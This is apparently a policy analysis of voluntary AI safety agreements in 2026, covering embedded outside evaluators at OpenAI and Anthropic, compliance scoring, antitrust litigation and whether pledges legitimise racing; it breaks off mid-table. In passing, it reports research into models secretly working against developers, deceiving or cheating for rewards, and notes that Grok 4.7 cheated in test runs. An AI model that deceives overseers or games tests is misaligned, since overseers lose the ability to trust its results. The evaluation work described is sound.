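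The comparison with bank supervisors is weakest on authority, because a supervisor has legal powers and METR has access only by invitation. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. Gyges is therefore right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but METR can inform people who have that power, as it did in the November assessment.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

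OpenAI took longer to put its promise into practice. On 22 September it published its principles for outside assessors, which would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise, the company announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

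| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | six people for four months, with selected models and training records |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
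| Transluce | how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | six weeks from early December, with a handful of models |

The agreements give the assessors some protection against censorship. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research describes this right to explain the limits as essential to the pilot in its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

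*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sends staff to work inside OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve the staff. The team can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is severe because embedding matters most for internal models; outsiders can test released ones anyway. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will also publish a list of the access it requested and the requests OpenAI refused.

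Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks talking to employees is important because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. If employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

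OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may well happen, since Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI had spent the autumn tightening its security, which makes its caution understandable but doesn't explain why Altman promised more.

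Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. He also notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, without mentioning the promise. The Accord does not specify how much an outside evaluator may see, so this joint agreement may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one its chief executive had set two weeks earlier.

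The agreements are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice, because Apollo and Transluce will now write their own reports. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (*Indicator Survey Responses 02*, 2025) that outside testers needed its approval to publish results from before a model's release. It published agreed excerpts itself and had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

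### Why OpenAI followed, and who else might

Altman made his promise within hours of Amodei's essay, before Anthropic had published any terms or results. He can't have learned from Anthropic's example how much the practice would burden a company or whether a company could survive it, and OpenAI already knew from the spring pilot that it was possible. Anthropic's pledge more likely worked by making a refusal look bad. OpenAI also had its own reasons to agree after the Hugging Face attack. By the time it signed the November agreements, the White House was considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The episode is good evidence that rivals under similar pressure quickly copy each other's promises, but weak evidence that they do so because somebody has shown a practice is feasible.

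Google, Meta and xAI have signed the Accord, which commits each of them to using an outside auditor or evaluator. Google and Meta had already taken part in METR's spring pilot, but xAI had not. These commitments fall short of the continuous, employee-like access that Amodei proposed. Even if all three companies granted that access, the practice would have spread only among companies that had already joined a safety agreement.

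Outsiders can nevertheless learn more from the autumn's agreements than Altman could have known in September. The published terms cover payment, staff approval, redactions and disputes, so another developer could copy most of them. The work directly required also looks small. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come to about half a year of work for one person, and Apollo's pilot to two years. Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend far more, but that money is for building up a new field, not for admitting one team.

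The larger drawback is the risk that trade secrets leak, which no company has quantified. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each has to trust it not to carry information to the other. Developers outside the agreement may also struggle to find qualified evaluators. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the systems they review, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. With so few experienced teams, a developer that wanted to adopt the practice later might have to wait.

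A developer such as DeepSeek has less reason to let an outside organisation examine its unreleased models, because it probably competes with Anthropic for few recruits. Letting an American organisation examine them could also be politically impossible. A Chinese institute could do it instead, but a Western coalition would then have to decide whether to trust the results.

### From cheap practices to costly ones

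Companies have copied safety practices that were easy to adopt, most notably published safety frameworks, which later became law. This doesn't show that they would copy a slowdown. Suppose that matching a rival's responsible practice benefits a company by 3 points a month, because it helps with recruitment and reputation. The company will admit evaluators if the burden of doing so is 1 point, but will not slow down if that burden is 5. Someone who sees it admit evaluators can conclude only that the benefit is at least 1 point.

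The weaker version that OpenAI adopted also gives a rough upper limit on what such pressure can achieve. The pressure was not enough that autumn to make OpenAI open its internal messages and let staff talk freely to evaluators, which would have been a bigger concession than the agreements it signed. If the pressure couldn't secure full access for evaluators, it is unlikely to make a company give up months of development.

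A developer that refuses to admit evaluators when a competitor does gains little beyond keeping its own secrets, but one that refuses to slow down when a competitor does may take the lead. How much a developer loses by slowing down therefore depends on how many others join, so an outsider cannot infer from one company's experience how much it would lose itself.

Outsiders need to know whether a company can wait for long and remain competitive, since its technical ability to wait is not in doubt. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show this. If rivals copied Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, that would be better evidence than any number of evaluators could provide. A longer wait by a company without a comfortable lead would be better still.

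## Whether voluntary agreements reassure the public falsely and delay regulation

When a few companies adopt a safety practice, voters and legislators may conclude that the companies have the danger under control. They may then stop pushing for a law that would have protected the public better.

This criticism claims that signatories do less than people believe, and that this belief weakens demand for binding rules. The two claims need different evidence. An agreement can delay a stricter law even if companies keep their promises, and breaking those promises does little to weaken demand for binding rules if everybody expects it.

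Companies breaking their promises and a law becoming less likely are worse together than either is alone. In the earlier example with invented numbers, an agreement that lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent was worthwhile as long as the chance of a law, originally 40 per cent, stayed above 25 per cent. If the companies keep only half of their promise, and the agreement lowers the risk only to 9.5 per cent, the chance of a law must stay above 33 per cent. A fall of seven percentage points would then be enough to make the agreement harmful.

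### What companies did after the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described.

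The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had only had five months to act.

That average includes companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which contribute little to catastrophic risk. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, matter much more. These six companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten.

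| Commitment | Average of all 16 companies | Average of the six Forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 17% | 44% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% | 75% |
| Internal and external testing for dangers | 35% | 67% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 83% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 81% |
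| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% |

The score for marking content is high partly because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so got most of the points automatically. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the overall average falls to about 47 per cent.

Companies scored worst on security. (Wang and colleagues also give the average security score as 23 per cent, which is correct if Palantir gets full marks instead of none.) Meta's zero means little, since Meta published the weights of its main models anyway. But among the other Forum members, only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. If the rest really had none, thieves could have stolen their models and erased the lead that a coalition needs in order to slow down.

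Security is also where companies have the best reason to stay silent, and their silence is the study's main limitation. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish what they did, so a missing point may mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. The scores can also be too generous. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

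The study therefore measures how much of the companies' conduct outsiders could confirm. It also cannot show how much of that conduct the pledge caused. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the eight that followed averaged 45, but the companies that already cared most about safety may have been the first to sign. The study does establish that the White House set up no way to monitor compliance, so anyone reassured by the announcement was trusting the companies to keep their word.

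### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company published its safety framework by the February 2025 deadline. That month, the Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, reported that companies had fallen short of their commitments.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues also counted eight signatories still without a framework, including all three Chinese ones.

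The deadline probably changed what some companies did. More than half of the companies with frameworks announced them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But European law was about to require something similar, so the announcements cannot be attributed to the promise alone.

Fewer companies wrote down when they would stop developing or deploying a model, which was the most important part of the Seoul promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Fewer than half of the twenty signatories had therefore set the conditions that the promise's strongest clause implied. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies, then reported that four of the companies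 with conditions for halting development had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The frameworks are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Most companies leave important decisions open with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". These criteria are harsh for a young industry, but a framework that combined the best clause from each company would have scored 54 per cent.

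The charge of false reassurance also depends on what people thought companies had promised, and there is much less evidence about that than about what companies did. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, explained that the policy had no legal force and defined no thresholds, but readers who saw only the headline could easily have imagined a working device. The headline shows how a promise to write a policy can come to sound like a safeguard, though it doesn't show what the public believed.

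### Why companies might restrain themselves to avoid a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of when an industry benefits from forestalling a law. In the model, companies first choose how much to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise and press for regulation, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides try to influence the rules. Citizens organise only if they expect to gain more than they spend on the campaign, so companies volunteer just enough restraint that a campaign is not worthwhile.

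In the example with four developers whose risks add up, a law that cut each one's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 3 to 1 per cent would lower the total from 11.5 to 3.9 per cent. Suppose people consider the effort of winning such a law as bad as 3 percentage points of risk. Without any voluntary restraint, the law would lower the total by 7.5 points, a net gain of 4.5, so they campaign for it.

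Three of the developers can prevent this by each cutting their own risk to 1.3 per cent. The total risk then falls to 6.7 per cent, and the law would reduce it by only another 2.8 points, less than the 3 points needed to justify a campaign.

| What happens | Yearly risk | Public's gain after any campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody volunteers, and a campaign wins the law | 3.9% | 4.5 points |
| Three developers cut their chances to 1.3%, and nobody campaigns | 6.7% | 4.7 points |
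| They promise 1.3% but reach only 2%, and nobody campaigns | 8.7% | 2.8 points |
| They promise 1.3% and change nothing, and nobody campaigns | 11.5% | none |

In the second row, the public is slightly better off than with a law because it didn't have to campaign for one, and the companies have avoided stricter rules. Maxwell and colleagues found conditions under which self-regulation benefits everyone in this way. But the risk of catastrophe is almost 3 points higher than under the law, so even an honest agreement that satisfies the public can leave the world in more danger than a law would.

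The third and fourth rows show the added effect of false reassurance. The public does not campaign because it believes the risk is 6.7 per cent, when the true figure would have justified a campaign. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler) similarly argues that the benefits of self-regulation depend on a genuine effort by the companies.

Companies' restraint also has to last, but they have less reason to keep a promise once campaigners stop pressing them. People would have to notice that companies had stopped keeping it before they could organise again, and AI is advancing so fast that they might be too late.

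The model also gives some reason for optimism. Few people would consider a political campaign as bad as a 3-point yearly risk of catastrophe. If they considered it as bad as a 1-point risk, the three developers could not prevent the law even by cutting their own chances of causing a catastrophe to zero, because a law would still lower the fourth developer's chance from 3 to 1 per cent. A partial coalition has trouble dissuading a well-informed public from campaigning, since it cannot promise that outsiders will show restraint. In practice, though, each campaigner has to put in the effort while everybody shares the benefit, so people may fail to organise even when a law is clearly worthwhile.

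Maxwell and colleagues also studied real companies and found that toxic releases fell where membership of conservation groups grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that the threat of regulation makes companies restrain themselves. It does not show whether that restraint then weakens the demand for regulation.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments to test how companies' voluntary programmes affected support for government regulation. The participants were voters, government officials, and activists reached with the help of the Audubon Society, all of whom can demand environmental rules. The experiments covered six issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

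Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less willing to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023) reports a later replication that found no effect in the full sample, even though it used the version in which the whole industry takes part. Among participants who passed a check on whether they had registered the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, a marginally significant result. The same researchers ran an experiment about neonicotinoids, a class of pesticides, and found that news of voluntary action had opposing effects on support for regulation. People who thought companies were already fixing the problem tended to support regulation less, but another change in participants'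 beliefs was associated with more support.

The researchers concluded that voluntary efforts are unlikely to have much effect on the general public's support for regulation. That seems right on this evidence, but laws depend most on a few hundred officials and the activists who press them, and the replication tested neither group. An official who wants to avoid a difficult vote can use a voluntary programme as an excuse even if no voter finds it convincing.

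Applied to AI, the original finding suggests that partial agreements should reassure people less than complete ones. However, the effect depends on whether an agreement looks complete. The White House Accord included all five of the best-known American developers, and a voter who does not think about Chinese companies could mistake those five for the whole industry. The Paris Call should be less reassuring because three of the five did not sign it.

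### Whether it has happened with AI

In February 2024, the British government wrote in its response to a consultation on AI regulation that it would consider legislation only if it was not sufficiently confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively. Three months later it co-hosted the Seoul summit, where sixteen companies made new voluntary commitments. Critics fear that voluntary agreements will delay regulation through this kind of reasoning, although a government that preferred not to legislate could have found other reasons to wait.

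The American record fits the theory less well. In October 2023, three months after the first White House commitments, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Donald Trump later rescinded the order, while the commitments remained in place. Congress has passed no law on frontier models in the three years since, but the commitments are probably not the reason. Rubio-Licht observes that the Trump administration does not believe AI poses the kinds of risks the industry describes, so it would probably see little need for regulation even without the commitments.

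California legislators treated developers' voluntary practices as a reason to legislate. But the concern about false reassurance has also been used against regulation. When Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models.

David Sacks came closest to using the Accord as a reason to stop when he treated it as a finished achievement. The public does not seem to have been so easily satisfied, judging by the November elections. The Accord could still have had a smaller effect, and a poll showing that most people favour regulation wouldn't rule that out, because they might have favoured it more strongly without the Accord. A survey could test this by describing the Accord to a random half of its respondents and telling some of that half that it carries no penalties and, as Gan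 points out, sets no limit on speed.

The best evidence against a deliberate attempt to forestall regulation is that several companies asked for a law themselves in September 2026. In Maxwell's model, companies restrain themselves so that nobody will ask for one. Amodei's plan relied on government support, and OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act. Musk's proposal that American developers and three or four leading Chinese ones test one another's models before release did not need a law. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who led an international scientific report on AI risks, welcomed the earlier Seoul promises but wanted formal regulation to back them up.

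A company can still forestall a strict law by asking for a weak one, an objection critics made to Anthropic's draft bill. Public statements are also an unreliable guide to lobbying. In July the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial behavior or positions on legislation. Its evidence ends in June, so it cannot show whether the September demands were more sincere. How the companies act once Congress starts to negotiate penalties will be better evidence.

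### What a broken promise reveals

The main reply to these criticisms is that a public promise gives people a standard by which they can see a company fail. Wang and colleagues could score the White House signatories because those companies had said what they would do. DeepSeek never accepted the Seoul deadline, so nobody can accuse it of missing it.

Public pledges can make it easier to notice when developers weaken their commitments, as the retreat from pause pledges shows. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, so anyone can compare their wording. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the four companies for "moving the goalposts", Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) brought the criticism to a wide audience. A developer that had never promised to pause could have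 made the same decision to continue development unnoticed.

Outsiders can tell whether a company has weakened a promise only if the promise is specific. Stelling and colleagues note that when a company states exactly how much risk it will accept, any later weakening is visible. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25 per cent on this criterion, and they often used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. When a company rewrites its framework without recording the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders struggle to tell whether it has made a sensible correction or weakened its commitments. Private information sharing is even harder to check. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information on threats and dangerous capabilities, but it did not say which members took part or what kinds of incidents they covered.

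Someone also has to be able to act when a failure occurs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. This matters less since January 2026, when California law began requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The four companies that backed away from their pledges to pause faced bad publicity, but no regulator could make them restore those pledges.

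Criticizing only the companies that make promises may lead them to promise less. Also grading companies that make no promises reduces this problem. The institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, which signed nothing at Seoul, and Mistral, which signed but published no framework. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, despite its retreat.

To make promises easier to check, Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months what they have done about each commitment and what they changed because of it. For the White House Accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027, in time for the new Congress to read them before deciding whether to regulate the companies by law.

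## Whether an agreement protects its members and makes racing respectable

Regular reports would show whether companies keep their promises, but critics also object to agreements that every member keeps. Some accuse the companies of using safety to protect their market position at the expense of customers and competitors. Others argue that a modest agreement makes a dangerous project look responsible, so it attracts researchers, investors and political allies it would not otherwise have.

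An agreement could protect its members from competition and still make everyone safer. It could also make the race seem respectable even if all its members were sincere, because the harm comes from other people trusting the members too much.

### How safety can protect a company

David Sacks called the pacing proposals a bid for regulatory capture, and a safety agreement could indeed help its members. If the leading developers all slow down, none of them has to spend as much to stay ahead, while customers pay the same price for products that improve more slowly. Safety rules can also burden small companies more than large ones. An audit that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 20 per cent at a start-up that earns $50 million. Legislators can exempt start-ups, as California did by limiting SB 53's main duties to developers with revenues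 above $500 million.

A partial slowdown is a poor way to protect a company, though, because outsiders can use the time to catch up. Critics can't easily argue both that a slowdown hands the lead to Chinese companies and that it shields American ones from competition, unless an American law held back start-ups in the United States and had no effect in China. The charge that an agreement entrenches its members is therefore most serious when they ask the government to bind their competitors too, or to exempt the members from competition law.

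Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Trump asked why industry leaders wanted rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". If he is right, companies that ask for strict rules are hardly protecting themselves, unless they expect to get weak ones.

An agreement that serves its members' interests can still reduce risk. In Gan's model, competing labs do best under a common rule that nearly halts capability research, and that rule also removes most of the risk. But a judge who sees competitors agree to slow down can't tell from that alone whether they want to prevent a catastrophe or limit competition.

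### The lawsuit of September 2026

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's xAI) on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that a slowdown gives subscribers less for their money. They are asking the federal court for the Northern District of California for an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

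*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint that relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also allege that the coordination began to form in July, when senior staff from several companies signed "Pacing the Frontier".

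The companies' worries about the law have become part of the case against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were coordinating because they had asked about a waiver, and that going ahead without one showed intent.

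The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, presents the suit as a defence of safety, warning that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control the safeguards.

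The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that an agreement existed. Companies may lawfully act alike if each decides for itself, and since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement for such a case to proceed. The four leaders endorsed slower development without settling any terms, so their endorsements are weak both as a safety measure and as evidence of a conspiracy. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it points to private contacts, although working together on safety tests is very different from agreeing on speed. There is no public sign yet of a ruling or a settlement.

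### When slowing down together is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, or automatically, and refuse to consider why the companies made them. These include agreements to fix prices and agreements to restrict output, meaning how much the companies produce or sell.

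Felstead, a researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat a joint pause as an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. In that case the companies could not defend themselves by showing how dangerous their models were. The table summarises Felstead's view of the main possibilities.

| What developers do | Likely legal treatment |
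|---|---|
| One developer pauses alone | little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Several do safety research together | rule of reason, if the project is well drafted |
| Each hires the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Several sign an agreement to pause | may be automatically illegal |
| All obey a law that requires a pause | largely free of risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

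A well-designed pause is also easier to challenge in court. Firm commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for defectors make a pause more likely to hold, but they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A conditional commitment could cause similar trouble, because a company that publishes the exact terms on which it would slow down gives its rivals something definite to accept. The plaintiffs in *Buist* already read Amodei's much vaguer essay as an offer.

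The rule of reason would not guarantee that the developers win either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them. But a badly built bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the developers would have to rely mainly on the scale of the danger.

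Legal uncertainty can deter cooperation that a court would eventually allow. Even a company that expects to win may want to avoid years of litigation, further class actions, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy. Felstead (2026) gave this warning in June, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, less than three months before the consumers sued. Felstead also suggests that such fears may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation in 2025 focused on models they had already released. That is a guess, since the companies also had trade secrets to protect.

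The same article finds a possible problem in OpenAI's charter, which promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI can decide alone to stop competing, but assisting a rival would probably require that rival's consent, and the two might then have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### Whether safety work has to wait for an exemption

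Altman says OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but doesn't "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before it starts providing confidence in its models. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, reports that he also promised to slow down without waiting for Congress, while insisting that pacing is not stopping. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, supports part of this in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, where he argues that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about an antitrust waiver suggests.

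They are right about most practice commitments. A company needs no exemption to admit evaluators, improve its security, or delay its own training run. Anthropic delayed one of its own in November. Developers need one another most for a joint limit on speed, which is legally much riskier.

Congress could reduce the legal risk without a general exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research, and can limit damages to actual losses. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions tied to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, under a transparent process with a time limit and regular review. Another possible model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats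 without breaking antitrust law.

Regulators could help sooner by issuing new guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the old ones in December 2024 and asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance. The most secure legal basis for a pause, though, would be a law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a stated threshold.

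An exemption has little political support. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports an attempt to pass one, but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and permission to agree on limits. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he isn't hostile to all cooperation. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" but still want safety talks to go ahead in some form.

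Much depends on how broad an exemption the companies are asking for. Amodei's essay mentioned a narrow waiver for conversations between developers, which would let them compare dangerous test results but would not make a coordinated slowdown legal. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a request to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit such a slowdown. The broad exemption could do more for safety, but it would also give the companies more cover for ordinary collusion.

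### How an agreement could make racing respectable

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks companies should not police themselves. He thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and expects the company to revise them whenever they get in its way. Anthropic already does much of the testing and auditing that it wants the government to require of others. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf concludes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

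Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose severe fines. An evaluator who lacks such backing and is paid a fifth as much as the AI developer's employees at the next desk will eventually apply to work for the developer. Karpf compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Anthropic offered a job to one of METR's evaluators, which lends this some support, although the evaluator declined.

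If Karpf is right, embedded evaluators could make a company look well supervised without supervising it effectively, but that doesn't show that the company will build dangerous systems any faster. Mowshowitz gives part of the missing argument when he objects that Anthropic's race to the top also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence. He adds that Amodei has to believe good choices can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else could justify the strategy. Someone who shares that belief can join a frontier developer with a clear conscience, while someone who thinks even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz does, will see joining as adding to the danger.

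The full argument that agreements increase risk by legitimising the race has four premises:

1. An agreement makes people trust its members more.
2. That trust brings the members more talent, money or political support.
3. Without the agreement, the companies would be trusted less and would build more slowly.
4. The extra speed does more harm than the agreed safety measures do good.

The case for the fourth premise is stronger than it might seem, at least for modest agreements. In Gan's scenario, each month of safety research cuts later danger by about 8 per cent. An agreement that made every model 10 per cent less dangerous would therefore lose its whole benefit if it made the most dangerous systems arrive just over five weeks sooner. Over the scenario's 18 months, that is a speed increase of only about 7 per cent. An agreement that halved the danger would lose its whole benefit if those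 systems arrived eight months sooner. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, these limits double to about eleven weeks and sixteen months.

It is much harder to show that the companies would build more slowly without the agreement. The best evidence comes from Amodei, who says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He counts this as a success, but critics can read it as proof that a reputation for safety brings talent into the race. The effect on the race depends on where those people would otherwise have worked. If 1,000 people join a company because it seems responsible, and 800 of them would have worked for another frontier developer, the industry gains only 200. Some of those 200 may work on safety and make the systems less dangerous.

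Jan Leike's career shows how difficult this is to judge. He resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic later that month. Anthropic's reputation may have kept a leading researcher in the industry, but it may equally have kept him working on alignment with more access to advanced models than he would otherwise have had. That reputation came largely from the company's own policies, so a joint agreement deserves little of the credit or blame.

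### The case for the companies

The companies were racing before they signed anything together. OpenAI released ChatGPT almost eight months before the first White House commitments, and DeepSeek came close to the best American models without signing any of the joint documents. Less trusted developers have not obviously built more slowly. xAI did not join the 2023 commitments, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs, yet the company still competes with the leaders. Agreements may have made the race somewhat faster, but the race probably did not depend on them. Investors who believe in a market worth trillions of dollars have a reason to fund faster development whether or not a company has signed a safety pledge.

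Staff and critics can also use pledges to put pressure on the companies. More than 1,100 employees publicly asked for help with slowing down, and outside reviewers widely publicized the companies' retreat from their promises to pause. An agreement can therefore reduce trust in members that break it. This argument is weaker for pledges so modest that a company can keep them while racing at full speed, as with the White House Accord.

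An agreement that costs its members money is weak evidence of self-interest, but only if the sacrifice is real and the members had a choice. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, so the company may not have given up much of its lead. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into its decisions. A company can also profit from a costly rule that hurts its rivals more. If a rule costs a leading developer $50 million and its closest competitor $200 million, the leader might support it for purely commercial reasons.

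### Telling a sincere coalition from a protective one

The companies' conduct is better evidence of their aims than their statements about them.

| Subject | Conduct that suggests sincerity | Conduct that suggests protection | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
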